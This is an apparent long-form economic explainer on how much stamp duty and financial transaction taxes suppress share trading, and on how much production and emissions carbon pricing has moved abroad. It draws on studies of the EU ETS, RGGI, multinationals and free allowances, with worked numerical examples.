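Investors can also trade less. Several studies have estimated the elasticity of turnover with respect to the total cost of trading, which includes brokers' fees and dealers' margins as well as tax. In a Bank of England paper from 1985, Jackson and O'Donnell used British data from 1964 to 1984, a period in which the tax rate changed twice. Their method allowed trading to adjust gradually. If α is the effect of last quarter's trading on this quarter's and β is the immediate effect of costs, then

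long-run elasticity = β / (1 − α)

Campbell and Froot's preferred estimate is −1.65, with a range of −0.9 to −1.7 across versions. (Their printed coefficients, 0.55 for α and −0.48 for β, give only −1.07, so either there is a misprint or the full equation contains further cost terms.) A later study of several countries by Ericsson and Lindgren found −1.2 to −1.5. Campbell and Froot summarise these British and international results as about −1 to −1.7.

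Stamp duty made up about half the cost of trading British shares in the early 1990s, so abolishing it would have halved that cost. Turnover would then have doubled if its elasticity with respect to trading cost was −1, and more than tripled if it was −1.7. On these figures, the tax was suppressing between 50 and 70 per cent of the trading Britain would otherwise have had.

A simple comparison with the United States suggests a smaller effect. In 1992, London's turnover relative to market value was 62 per cent of that on the main American markets. Even if stamp duty explained the entire gap, it would have reduced trading by only 38 per cent, and the two countries' markets differed in many other ways.

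There are good reasons to distrust the larger estimates. Jackson and O'Donnell began with 37 coefficients and only 83 observations, which makes it easy to mistake chance for a real pattern. Governments may also have cut the tax because trading was weak, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. Like the Swedish estimate, the larger estimates don't separate trades that stopped from trades that moved, in this case into receipts and derivatives. The effect on all trading in British companies is therefore probably smaller than the elasticities imply.

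The elasticities help explain why the same tax can have different effects in different markets. American institutions paid about 30 basis points to trade American shares in the early 1990s. A British-style tax would have increased that to 80. Campbell and Froot calculated that taxable trading would then fall by 62 per cent with an elasticity of −1 and by 81 per cent with −1.7. A tax that might have raised around $10 billion a year if nobody changed their behaviour would have raised $4 billion or $2 billion, respectively.

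### France, Italy and the European proposal

France adopted the issuance principle in August 2012. It taxes purchases of shares in companies that have their registered office in France and a market value above €1 billion, whatever the nationality of the buyer or the location of the exchange. The rate began at 0.2 per cent, rose to 0.3 per cent in 2017 and has been 0.4 per cent since April 2025. Since December 2012 the tax has also covered depositary receipts, whose exclusion is one of the main gaps in the British system. But it applies only to an investor's net purchases over a day, so someone who buys and sells the same number of shares before the close owes nothing.

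Because smaller French companies were exempt from the tax, economists could compare taxed and untaxed shares on the same exchange before and after it began. In *The impact of the French securities transaction tax on market liquidity and volatility*, Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk (2016) made this comparison and a second one with foreign companies. They found that trading fell, but detected no significant change in volatility or in how far a trade moves the price. In *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, Colliard and Hoffmann (2017) also found that trading fell, but they concluded that this fall made the market less liquid and that shares passed from short-term to long-term investors.

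Italy followed in March 2013 with a tax on shares in companies that have their registered office there. It charged about 0.1 per cent on trades on an exchange and about 0.2 per cent on others, and later that year it extended the tax to derivatives based on Italian shares. A contract for difference is therefore less useful for avoiding the tax than it is in Britain.

The European Commission proposed a broader tax in 2013 for 11 countries, including France, Germany and Italy. The minimum rates were 0.1 per cent on shares and bonds and 0.01 per cent on derivatives. The tax combined the issuance principle with a residence principle, under which a trade is taxable if one of the parties is based in a participating country. If a Frankfurt bank bought American shares from a New York bank, the trade would be taxable because the Frankfurt bank is based in Germany. A New York bank's purchase of shares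 in a German company from a Singapore bank would also be taxable, because the company is German. To escape both rules, an investor would have to deal with a bank outside the participating countries and choose a security issued outside them. The governments never agreed on the details, and the proposal has not become law.

### Does the British tax still do harm?

A tax can keep its base and still be a bad tax. One common complaint is that stamp duty lowers share prices, because a buyer today also has to allow for the tax that every later buyer will pay. Stulz works through an example in which shares change hands every two years and investors discount future sums at 8 per cent a year. The fall in price is the sum of all those discounted payments:

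0.5% + 0.5%/1.08² + 0.5%/1.08⁴ + … = 3.5%

Companies would then have to offer investors a return about a quarter of a percentage point higher each year before tax, so some investments would no longer be worthwhile. The same calculation gives a fall in price of almost 7 per cent for shares that change hands every year, and just under 1 per cent for shares that change hands every ten years. These figures are illustrative and assume that investors cannot avoid the tax. Still, the logic is sound, and it fits the fall in Swedish share prices on the day of the first tax announcement.

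The government accepts part of this argument. Since 27 November 2025, buyers have paid no stamp duty on shares in newly listed companies for three years after listing. HMRC's *Stamp Duty Reserve Tax* (2025) says the relief aims to raise initial valuations, increase trading and encourage more companies to list in Britain. It estimates the cost at £25 million in 2025–26, rising to £50 million a year from 2028–29, and forecasts no significant effect on the wider economy. This is a small concession, costing about 1 per cent of what the tax raises on shares, and it does not cover companies that have been listed for longer.

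Weil's *UK Listing Relief* (2025), a law firm's note, reports that companies choosing where to list generally see the tax as a disadvantage of London, and that the rate is among the highest in the world. Investors cannot escape the tax by moving their trades, but a company can sometimes spare them the tax by changing where it incorporates or lists. A new firm can incorporate abroad. A British one can issue new shares into an American clearance service, where later trades are generally untaxed, and the draft law also waives the 1.5 per cent charge for some transfers of existing shares made as part of a new listing.

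It is unclear how often stamp duty has decided where a company lists. A company choosing between London and New York also considers the price investors will pay for its shares, where its competitors are listed and what rules it must follow. The main rate has been 0.5 per cent since 1986, so the duty alone cannot explain a recent change in where companies list, although it may matter more now that other trading costs have fallen.

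The October 2026 Budget left the rate unchanged, and Investment Week's *Lack of stamp duty reform a 'missed opportunity'* (2026) reported complaints from the investment industry. If stamp duty were abolished, the Treasury would have to replace more than £4 billion a year, or rely on higher share prices and more trading to raise more from other taxes. The three-year exemption may provide better evidence on listings, since HMRC says it will consider evaluating it once it has five years of data.

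## How much production and pollution has carbon pricing moved abroad?

A carbon price is easier to avoid than British stamp duty, because a steelmaker can make the same steel in a country that doesn't charge for emissions. Even so, most estimates of carbon leakage from past data are below about 15 per cent, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Swedish share trading. Model forecasts of leakage are higher, and a few activities, such as generating electricity for neighbouring American states, seem to move much more easily than others.

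### Three ways for emissions to move

When a carbon price makes European steel more expensive, some buyers switch to steel from countries such as Turkey, where mills can produce more with their existing furnaces. *Analysis of the competitive situation and the carbon leakage risk* (Thie, Görlach and colleagues, 2026) calls this operational leakage. Mills decide how much to produce over short periods, so they respond mainly to the current carbon price.

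A steel company can also build its next furnace abroad, which Thie and colleagues call investment leakage. A furnace lasts for decades, so investors consider both current and expected carbon prices in each country.

Emissions can also move without any lost sales or new plants, through the price of fuel. When European firms burn less coal, oil and gas, world fuel prices fall and people elsewhere burn more. In a simple market for one fuel, the leakage rate through this channel is

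L = (f × d) / (f × d + s)

where f is the share of the fuel burned outside the region with the carbon price, d is the percentage by which demand there rises when the fuel price falls by 1 per cent, and s is the percentage by which producers then cut supply. Suppose f is 90 per cent and d is 0.5. If s is 1, L is 31 per cent. If s is 4, producers leave much more of the unwanted fuel in the ground, and L is only 10 per cent.

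*Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) simulated EU climate policy with a model of the world economy. More emissions leaked through fuel prices than through lost competitiveness, unless fuel supply responded strongly to price and fuel demand responded weakly.

Carbon pricing can also reduce emissions abroad. If it leads European firms to develop cleaner methods, plants elsewhere may adopt them, which can make the leakage rate negative.

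Each kind of study can detect only some of these movements:

| Kind of study | Sales lost to foreign producers | Investment placed abroad | Cheaper fuel burned elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante models of the world economy | Yes | Usually not, because most assume that capital stays put | Yes |
| Ex post studies of trade | Yes | Only if the new plants export to the region with the carbon price | No |
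| Ex post studies of foreign investment | No | Yes, but in money or subsidiaries, not tonnes | No |
| Ex post studies of emissions within companies | No | Yes, if the same company owns both plants | No |

The "No" entries in the last column matter because they include what may be the largest channel. Ex post studies usually compare firms or products that face a carbon price with others that don't. A fall in the world price of coal affects both groups, so the comparison largely cancels it out, and the measured rates below leave out this channel.

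### What the models forecast

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, collected 217 ex ante estimates of leakage rates from 25 modelling studies. The estimates ranged from −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent. The mean combines very different policies and models, and Chen and colleagues warn against applying it to any particular scheme.

They then looked for features that were associated with high or low forecasts. The forecast leakage rate was almost 5 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of world emissions under the carbon price, since a larger coalition leaves fewer places for production to move to. In one model they cite, by Paroussos and colleagues, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the EU's effort.

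Forecasts were also about 9 points lower if the policy included a border adjustment or a subsidy tied to output. Models of the whole economy gave rates 17 points lower than other models, many of which cover only the energy sector or one heavy industry. Two earlier reviews found the opposite, so the choice of model clearly affects the forecast, but it is hard to say in which direction.

More surprisingly, a higher carbon price went with less leakage. Taken literally, Chen and colleagues' estimate implies that a price $50 per tonne higher goes with a leakage rate about 10 percentage points lower. They describe the effect as close to zero, but their coefficient is for a price difference of only $1 per tonne. A higher price may reduce leakage by leading firms to clean up their plants at home, which also lowered the leakage rate in Perino and colleagues' example. The evidence is weak, though,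 because the effect was no longer statistically significant when Chen and colleagues left out the whole-economy models.

Modellers also have to assume how readily buyers will switch from home goods to foreign ones. Some models give much more leakage when buyers switch easily, although Chen and colleagues could not detect this effect across their sample. *A Model of the Model* (Karney, Fullerton and Baylis, 2025) identifies seven economic factors that together determine the leakage rate in a single forecast, so two models can agree on a rate for different reasons.

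The leakage rate can be much higher for one country acting alone than for a bloc. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) puts the rate for a Danish economy-wide carbon tax at about 70 per cent and attributes this to EU climate policies, which include the emissions cap that Denmark shares with its neighbours.

### Have imports replaced European production?

If European producers lose sales because of carbon pricing, Europe should import more carbon-intensive goods or export fewer. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for this in trade data, measured in money and in the carbon emitted to make the goods. They used four measures of how strict the policy was and examined each country's overall trade balance and its trade with individual partners. They found no evidence of leakage.

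Other trade studies mostly agree. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three of them and found an average effect close to zero. Most of this research covers years when industries at risk received generous free allowances, which sheltered them from much of the carbon price. A 2024 study by Wang and Kuusi, which used newer data on the carbon in imports, did find a small amount of leakage from the EU ETS.

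In an OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025) found more variation. They studied 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance apart. Economists can then test whether a policy moves trade away from the prediction. The median leakage rate was about 3 per cent, but the mean was 14 per cent.

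The gap between those two figures shows how uneven leakage is. Half of the country-sector pairs had rates of 3 per cent or less. If that half averaged 2 per cent, the other half must have averaged 26 per cent. Rates were higher in small open economies and in high-emission sectors such as basic metals. Carbon taxes and emissions trading increased both the volume of imports and the carbon emitted per unit imported, while support for clean technology tended to reduce the carbon emitted per unit.

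In *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues used data on aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries. They estimate that each extra dollar per tonne in the carbon price reduces emissions from cement and steel plants by 1.3 per cent, and that leakage through trade offsets about 13 per cent of the reduction. If the price rose by $10 per tonne, plants emitting 1,000 tonnes would cut about 130 tonnes, of which 17 would reappear abroad, leaving a net reduction of 113 tonnes. The researchers describe the 13 per cent as a back-of-the-envelope figure, but it is one of the few estimates for the industries that most worry governments.

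Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) tested climate laws of all kinds, not only carbon pricing. They compared each country's production emissions, which come from its own territory, with its consumption emissions, which include those from making its imports and exclude those from making its exports. If laws just replaced home production with imports, production emissions would fall and consumption emissions would not. In the first three years after a law passed, production emissions fell more than consumption emissions. But older laws had a bigger effect on consumption emissions, and the combined effect on net carbon imports was very small. In rich countries, the long-run leakage rate may even be negative.

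### French firms and their suppliers

The clearest evidence of movement in European trade comes from the customers of regulated plants. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, studied French manufacturers' imports from 2000 to 2019. They tested whether these firms shifted their purchases of goods whose makers come under the EU ETS, such as steel, cement and glass, towards countries outside the system. They used unregulated goods from the same countries as a comparison.

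Carbon pricing raised the share of the average manufacturer's regulated imports that came from outside the EU, from 29.7 per cent in 2004 to 34 per cent in 2019, partly because firms found new foreign suppliers. The same three economists write in Liberty Street Economics' *What Can Undermine a Carbon Tax?* (2026) that the shift grew substantially as carbon prices started to rise.

Coster and colleagues' result differs from an earlier finding by Colmer and colleagues that French firms covered by the EU ETS did not increase their imports. But Colmer and colleagues followed only regulated companies, such as steelworks, while Coster and colleagues also included companies that buy from them, such as carmakers. A carmaker may replace some of its steel with imports even if the steelworks that supplies it imports nothing extra.

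The French result measures a change in where imports come from, which is not enough to calculate the leakage rate, L. Suppose a carmaker imports 100 tonnes of steel a year, and the amount it buys from outside the EU rises from 29.7 to 34 tonnes. Making a tonne of steel initially emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide everywhere, so emissions outside the EU rise by 8.6 tonnes. If European mills don't change their methods, their emissions fall by the same amount and L is 100 per cent. If they also cut their emissions per tonne of steel by 10 per cent, the European reduction grows to 21.8 tonnes and L falls to 39 per cent. With a cut of 25 per cent, L is 21 per cent.

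Coster and colleagues also simulated a carbon price of €100 per tonne, holding total French spending constant. French firms bought more from outside the system, yet the emissions from making their inputs fell by 0.42 per cent. Some firms switched to inputs that the system does not regulate, and demand moved away from high-emitting European suppliers in countries such as Bulgaria and Romania. Their model covers only France, so they do not use it to estimate the effect on global emissions.

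Such shifts may not last. Wang (2025), in *Carbon Leakage through Supply Chain Adjustments*, studied how 29 European countries' imports from eight emerging economies, including China, India and Turkey, responded to unexpected tightening of EU carbon policy. Carbon-intensive imports from these economies rose by about 0.2 percentage points as a share of all inputs after two years, then returned to their earlier share. Wang measured the response to a single surprise, while French firms faced a policy that grew stricter over many years, so the two results may be compatible. Wang's result is harder to interpret because the response was about the same in high-emission and low-emission sectors. Wang suggests that the effects spread along supply chains, but a carbon price should still matter most where emissions are highest.

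### Have companies invested abroad instead?

*Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?* (Koch and Basse Mama, 2019) compared German multinationals covered by the EU ETS with similar ones outside it. The average effect on their investment abroad was −0.2 per cent. But the standard error was 0.16, and if this is a proportion, the data are consistent with anything from a fall to a rise of about 30 per cent. The result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence of no effect.

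A small group of more mobile firms did invest more abroad, but Koch and Basse Mama found that these firms were outside the energy-intensive sectors and emitted little carbon, so their investment moved few emissions. Across all the regulated firms, the number of affiliates outside the EU grew by 28 per cent relative to the comparison group, with a margin of 24 percentage points either way. An affiliate can be a sales office or a steelworks, so this growth does not necessarily mean that production moved, but companies may have been preparing sites to use later. In *Little to no evidence for alleged industrial exodus due to climate policy*, a press release from the German climate research institute PIK, Koch said that the flood of relocations predicted by company surveys had not happened but warned that this might change.

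Borghesi and colleagues found something similar in Italy. Regulated firms opened slightly more subsidiaries abroad, and production in their existing foreign subsidiaries grew by more, especially in sectors that trade a lot.

Chen and colleagues pooled 25 estimates from four studies and found that carbon pricing clearly increased investment outside the regulated regions. There was no such clear effect on trade. Some of the strongest evidence came from China, which tested emissions trading in a few regions before introducing a national system. Companies in the pilot regions placed more subsidiaries in other parts of China and abroad, even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 per tonne and the studies covered just the first few years. Chen and colleagues conclude that investment is the main way regulated regions have lost business because of carbon pricing. That is reasonable for the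 location of firms, but the studies measured subsidiaries or money invested rather than how many tonnes of carbon dioxide moved.

### Emissions inside multinational companies

A company that already owns plants on several continents can shift production without building anything. If carbon pricing were moving emissions abroad, such companies should be among the first to move theirs.

*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, including 261 regulated under the EU ETS. The companies had reported their emissions by region to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects climate data for investors. The main test was whether Europe's share of a company's emissions fell faster at regulated companies than at others.

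Suppose a company emits 60 tonnes in Europe and 40 elsewhere. If it moves 10 tonnes abroad, Europe's share of its emissions falls from 60 to 50 per cent. If it cuts 10 tonnes in Europe and changes nothing else, the share still falls, to 56 per cent. So although leakage would normally reduce Europe's share, a fall would not prove that leakage had happened.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no evidence of displacement on average, in energy-intensive companies, or towards countries with lax climate policies. In a 2021 version of the paper, they ruled out any leakage rate above 14 per cent and reported that regulated companies had also cut emissions outside Europe. They suggest that a company that develops cleaner technology for its European plants may also use it elsewhere.

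This is strong evidence about movement within large companies, but it doesn't show whether they lost sales to separate foreign firms. Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024) also note in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* that the survey mostly covers large listed companies, which may under-report their emissions. Ben-David and colleagues used the same survey and found that companies based in countries with strict environmental laws emitted less at home and more abroad. But they compared environmental regulation in general, so their result is weaker evidence about the effect of carbon prices.

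Instead of the survey, Känzig and colleagues used maps of estimated emissions around almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals, from 2010 to 2019. Carbon prices vary between European countries, so they compared companies by where in Europe they had operated before 2010. In 2019 an allowance cost about €24 per tonne, but the EU ETS covered only 44 per cent of Germany's emissions, so the average price across all German emissions was about €11. In Sweden, which also has a high carbon tax, the average was about €55.

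When a company's exposure to European carbon prices rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, emissions around its African subsidiaries rose by more than 2 per cent. Similarly, after France introduced a carbon tax in 2014, emissions around French-owned subsidiaries in Africa grew by about 2.4 per cent more than around those owned by companies in Germany, which did not introduce one. Companies facing higher carbon prices also invested less in Europe while their worldwide investment stayed about the same, which is consistent with moving some operations abroad.

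How much carbon this represents depends on how much the subsidiaries emitted before the increase. Suppose a company cuts its European emissions by 100,000 tonnes. If its African plants previously emitted 1 million tonnes, a 2 per cent increase adds 20,000 tonnes and L is 20 per cent. If they emitted only 100,000 tonnes, the same increase adds 2,000 tonnes and L is 2 per cent. The maps also can't separate a subsidiary's emissions from those of nearby businesses, which may account for some of the increase.

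Känzig and colleagues also found that total national emissions grew in low-income countries with close business ties to the parts of Europe where carbon prices rose most, by about 5 per cent for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. This is a large effect for a whole country, and it is harder to attribute to carbon prices than a change at a particular subsidiary, because many other things affect a country's emissions.

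Whether emissions that move abroad add to the global total depends partly on the host country's climate target. Almost every country has set one under the Paris Agreement. According to Thie and colleagues, if the host has a strict limit on its total emissions and keeps to it, it must offset the emissions from a new cement works with cuts elsewhere, so the global total doesn't rise. If the limit is too loose to constrain emissions, or the country has only promised to build more renewable energy, the extra emissions do add to the total.

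### Electricity trade between American states

Several north-eastern American states cap emissions from their power stations under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), and California has its own emissions trading system. Both regions can use existing lines to import power from states without a carbon price. A utility can therefore switch from a local coal plant to a plant across the state border almost immediately, and its customers get the same electricity.

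Chen and colleagues pooled 60 estimates from four studies of this trade. Generation outside the regulated states appeared to rise, although the margin of error just included zero. The increase in coal-fired generation was small but statistically significant. The estimated increase in other generation was much larger but much less certain, and the individual studies suggest that gas plants supplied a good deal of it.

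When gas plants outside the regulated states replace coal plants inside them, the leakage rate is lower than the share of the lost generation that moved. Suppose power stations in the regulated states generate 100 megawatt-hours less from coal, and gas plants across the border generate 100 more. All of the lost generation has moved, but if coal emits 1 tonne per megawatt-hour and gas half as much, emissions fall by 100 tonnes in the regulated states and rise by 50 elsewhere. L is therefore 50 per cent, and global emissions fall by 50 tonnes.

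Chen and colleagues cite two modelling studies with similar rates. Caron and colleagues estimated 45 per cent for California's system, and Daubanes and colleagues estimated 42 per cent in a model of switching from coal to gas. Daubanes and colleagues add that the United States exported more of the coal it no longer burned, and that gas production grew worldwide. Counting both effects could push the total above 100 per cent. A study of electricity trade alone would miss them because they occur in the fuel market.

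A fall in American gas prices during the same years complicates the evidence, because it would have led utilities to replace coal with gas even without a carbon price. Still, electricity is the clearest case of a carbon price moving production across a border, and the models and measurements agree better for it than for manufactured goods.

Some carbon prices, including those in the Chinese pilots, cover only part of a country. They might cause more leakage than national ones, because a company that moves between provinces keeps the same currency and national laws. But in Japan, companies covered by the Tokyo and Saitama schemes also cut emissions at their plants elsewhere.

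### Can all of these findings be right?

Suppose a carbon price covers two industries. The first cuts its emissions by 90 tonnes by improving its plants, and no production moves abroad. The second cuts 10 tonnes by producing less, and foreign rivals emit 8 tonnes more as they take over its customers. The second industry has a leakage rate of 80 per cent, but the rate for the two together is only 8 per cent. A study with a margin of error of 10 percentage points would find no statistically significant leakage, even though higher emissions abroad had offset most of the second industry's cut.

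This probably explains part of the disagreement. The OECD figures show the pattern directly, with a low median and a much higher mean. But it can't explain the whole disagreement, because Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also found no leakage among the companies that the European Commission considered most at risk.

Timing is another likely reason. Their data end in 2014 and Naegele and Zaklan's in 2011. Coster and colleagues found a significant shift in French imports only from 2013, and argue that the system had little force before the 2010s. The earlier studies could be right about the years they covered but miss a later change.

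An allowance cost about €24 in 2019, near the end of the period that most of the later studies cover. The price has since reached €100 at times and was around €70 in 2024, according to the Bundesbank's *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?* (2024). The low measured leakage rates are good evidence about what happened at modest carbon prices with generous free allocation, but much weaker evidence about what would happen at €100 without free allocation.

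## Why has so little heavy industry moved?

The German Environment Agency's *Approaches to Carbon Leakage in Carbon Pricing Policies* (2025) attributes the small leakage estimates to two things: factories are hard to relocate, and most carbon prices have been low, with extra protection for exposed industries. A higher carbon price might displace little industry if factories stayed mainly because moving is expensive. But if they stayed mainly because they paid almost nothing, past estimates are of little use in predicting the effect of a price of €80 per tonne paid in full.

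### What keeps a plant where it is

A steelworks combines coke ovens, blast furnaces, casting machines and rolling mills, usually on one site. Its owners can't take these abroad, and selling them would recover little of what they cost. A new site also needs workers who can run a furnace safely, and customers such as carmakers may have to test its steel before buying it.

Transport costs matter more for products that sell for less per tonne. Suppose cement sells for €100 a tonne and aluminium for €2,500, and shipping a tonne of either to a European customer costs €40. That adds 40 per cent to the price of cement but less than 2 per cent to the price of aluminium. Cement works therefore tend to be near their customers, while aluminium smelters can be far away.

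Companies build smelters where electricity is cheap. *Trends and projections in the EU-ETS in 2025* (Nissen, Cludius and colleagues, 2025) points to Iceland and Norway, which generate most of their power from sources such as hydropower and geothermal heat. Both countries belong to the EU ETS, so a smelter there is still covered by it. But an industry that will move for cheap power might also move to avoid a carbon price that makes its power more expensive.

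Even in cement, shipping costs deter imports only while the carbon price is low. Efficient plants emit about 0.69 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, the main ingredient of cement. At a carbon price of €5, those emissions cost about €3.50, far less than the €40 cost of shipping. At €80 they cost €55, so a producer that pays for all its emissions could lose customers to imports, especially near a port.

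Uncertainty about future policy gives firms another reason to stay. Suppose moving a plant costs €500 million. The move saves €80 million a year for ten years if free allowances end, but only €10 million a year if they continue. With a 70 per cent chance that they end, moving now has an expected gain of €90 million. But if the firm will know in a year whether they end, it can wait and move only if they do. It then has a 70 per cent chance of gaining €220 million over the remaining nine years, an expected gain of €154 million, so it waits.

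European firms have had plenty of reason to put off moving. The Dutch bank ING (2026) reported that the European Commission was due to consider a slower phase-out of free allowances from 2028. In July 2026 the Commission proposed letting companies keep them for longer, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026). Uncertainty about the rules can also delay investment in cleaner plants at home.

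### A low price that industry mostly did not pay

The price of an EU allowance rose above €30 in 2006 but fell almost to zero in 2007. Governments had issued too many allowances, and firms could not keep them for the next trading period. From 2008 the price was mostly between €10 and €20, but by 2012 it had fallen below €7. The financial crisis had reduced production, and firms could also use cheap credits from projects abroad. *Carbon intensity and corporate performance* (Cameron and Garrone, 2024) cites estimates of a surplus of 2 billion allowances at the start of 2013.

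The table gives later prices and the number of free allowances. The figures up to 2024 come from Nissen and colleagues, and those for 2025 come from *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), a report by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator.

| Year | Average price per tonne | Free allowances, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | €4.33 | 873 |
| 2017 | €5.76 | 740 |
| 2018 | €15.50 | 714 |
| 2019 | €24.72 | 697 |
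| 2021 | €54.15 | 546 |
| 2022 | €80.18 | 542 |
| 2023 | €83.60 | 537 |
| 2024 | €64.76 | 500 |
| 2025 | €74 | 492 |

Carbon prices rose from 2018 as the EU began to withdraw surplus allowances and later adopted stricter climate targets. High gas prices added to the increase in 2022 by leading power companies to burn more coal. The carbon price reached €90 in January 2026, fell to €64 in March and was €82.56 on 28 August, according to S&P Global's *EU carbon prices retreat from one-month highs as market awaits 2026 allocations* (2026).

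Industry paid the EU carbon price on only a small part of its emissions. The Brussels think tank Bruegel reports in *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) that free allowances have covered more than 90 per cent of industrial emissions. Until 2012, carbon-intensive industries as a whole received more allowances than they needed.

In 2024, free allowances still covered 98.6 per cent of emissions from cement and lime. The industry as a whole therefore had to buy allowances for only 1.4 per cent, which at that year's average price cost about 91 cents per tonne emitted. This cost may be unusually low, because output had recently fallen and free allocation adjusts to production with a delay.

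### How free allowances affect a firm's choices

A firm that receives free allowances still gains by cutting emissions, because it can buy fewer allowances or sell any it doesn't need. Suppose a steelmaker emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and receives 1.8 free allowances for each tonne of steel it makes. If it cuts those emissions by 0.1 tonnes, it buys 0.1 fewer allowances and saves about €8 at the August 2026 price. It would save the same amount if it had to buy all its allowances.

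Whether free allowances encourage a firm to stay depends on how the government allocates them. In the early years of the EU carbon market, governments based the allocation largely on a plant's past emissions. If a firm could keep those allowances after closing its plant, they would give it no reason to stay, because it could sell them and make its steel abroad.

Since 2013 the EU has allocated allowances using benchmarks based on the emissions per tonne of product at the most efficient 10 per cent of plants. It also adjusts each plant's allocation when production changes. The steelmaker in the example therefore loses 1.8 allowances, worth about €149, for each tonne of steel it stops making, so the allocation works as a subsidy for producing in Europe.

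This subsidy also keeps steel cheaper than it would be if mills paid for all their emissions, so builders and carmakers have less reason to cut back on steel or switch to cleaner materials.

The German Environment Agency and Bruegel both argue that free allocation also weakens the incentive to cut emissions. It does not in the simple example, but the benchmarks can weaken it in practice, because the EU gives the whole industry fewer free allowances in the next period if the most efficient firms cut their emissions. Industrial emissions fell by 15 per cent between 2005 and 2024, compared with 53 per cent for power stations and other combustion plants. Free allocation may explain part of this gap, but power companies also had cheaper ways to cut emissions.

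Firms can also profit from free allowances by raising their prices. A steelmaker that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so the firm may charge customers for the allowance even though it was free. Bruegel cites an estimate that 15 sectors made €26 billion to €46 billion in windfall profits between 2008 and 2019 from these price increases, surplus allowances and cheap foreign credits. Iron and steel producers and refineries made the most.

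### The carbon cost of a tonne of steel

Suppose, in round figures, that a European mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of blast-furnace steel. It sells the steel for €650 a tonne and earns €50 after all costs except carbon. The table shows what the mill would pay at the average carbon price in 2013 and at the price in late August 2026.

| Carbon price | Free allocation | Carbon cost per tonne of steel | Share of selling price | Share of margin |
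|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4.33 | 90% | €0.87 | 0.1% | 2% |
| €82.56 | 90% | €16.51 | 2.5% | 33% |
| €82.56 | None | €165.12 | 25% | 330% |

Suppose a foreign mill has the same costs as a European one but pays no carbon price, and shipping its steel to Europe costs €60 a tonne. With free allocation, the European mill can still supply European customers more cheaply, even at the 2026 carbon price. If its owners moved production abroad, they would spend €60 a tonne on shipping to save less than €17 in carbon costs, so they would lose money even if they got the new plant for nothing.

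Without free allocation, the European mill could raise its price by about €60 before imports became cheaper. That would cover little more than a third of its carbon cost, and the mill would lose €55 on every tonne. Foreign mills with spare capacity could take its customers without building new plants.

Building abroad might also pay. If the mill makes 4 million tonnes a year, moving would save about €420 million a year after shipping, enough to recover the cost of a €5 billion plant in about 12 years. But if the mill could avoid its emissions at home for €80 per tonne of steel, moving would save only €80 million, and the plant would take more than 60 years to pay for itself. Foreign mills with spare capacity would still have a cost advantage of €20 per tonne, so the European mill could lose sales even if its carbon cost were too low to justify moving.

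The example assumes that the EU has no charge on imports and that the foreign country never adopts a carbon price. The EU is gradually replacing free allocation with a border charge, so it plans to keep protecting its steelmakers.

### Which explanation fits better?

Multinational companies are a useful test, because many could shift production abroad without building new plants. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no such shift between 2007 and 2014, and concluded that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage. This supports the view that the charge was too small to cause relocation, although shipping costs and a lack of spare capacity may also have kept production in Europe.

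Differences between industries show that the cost of moving matters too. Electricity generation has moved between American states at modest carbon prices, because power companies could use existing lines and plants. Within manufacturing, the OECD study found more leakage in basic metals, which are relatively cheap to ship for their value.

Two earlier reviews, summarised by Cameron and Garrone, found that the EU ETS had no significant effect on firms' economic performance. The reviews attributed this to surplus allowances and to firms passing their carbon costs on to customers. The surplus supports the view that the charge was too small, but the price increases suggest that some firms were also protected from foreign competition. A firm that raises its prices loses customers if they can easily buy the same product for less elsewhere.

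Firms' own statements are weaker evidence because companies that say they might leave can receive more free allowances. The relocations that company surveys predicted had not happened when Koch and Basse Mama studied German firms. Bruegel also cites research by Ralf Martin and colleagues, who found from interviews with managers that free allowances overcompensated firms for the risk that they would leave.

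Evidence from firms that lost their free allowances would be more informative, but heavy industry has provided no clear test. Most power stations lost theirs in 2013, but they mainly serve customers on the European grid. In 2021 the EU cut the benchmark for grey cement clinker by 10 per cent, which cost a producer only about €4 per tonne of clinker at that year's carbon price. Industrial emissions fell over the next three years, but Nissen and colleagues attribute this mainly to high gas prices, which led firms to produce less and save some energy.

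The gas crisis imposed a much larger cost on European industry than carbon pricing has. Burning a megawatt-hour of gas emits about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of €80 a tonne adds about €16 to its cost. Gas prices rose by several times that amount in 2022. European producers of ammonia, which is used to make fertiliser, cut output sharply, and production began to recover only in 2024. Their plants were as hard to move as before, but this didn't keep production in Europe. Ammonia is an extreme case, since gas is its main raw material as well as its fuel, and some of the lost output may have stopped rather than moved abroad.

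On balance, the small charge explains the low leakage rates measured so far better than moving costs do. With 90 per cent free allocation, most heavy industry had little to gain by moving, even where moving was fairly cheap. Moving costs probably matter more for which industries would leave first and how quickly.

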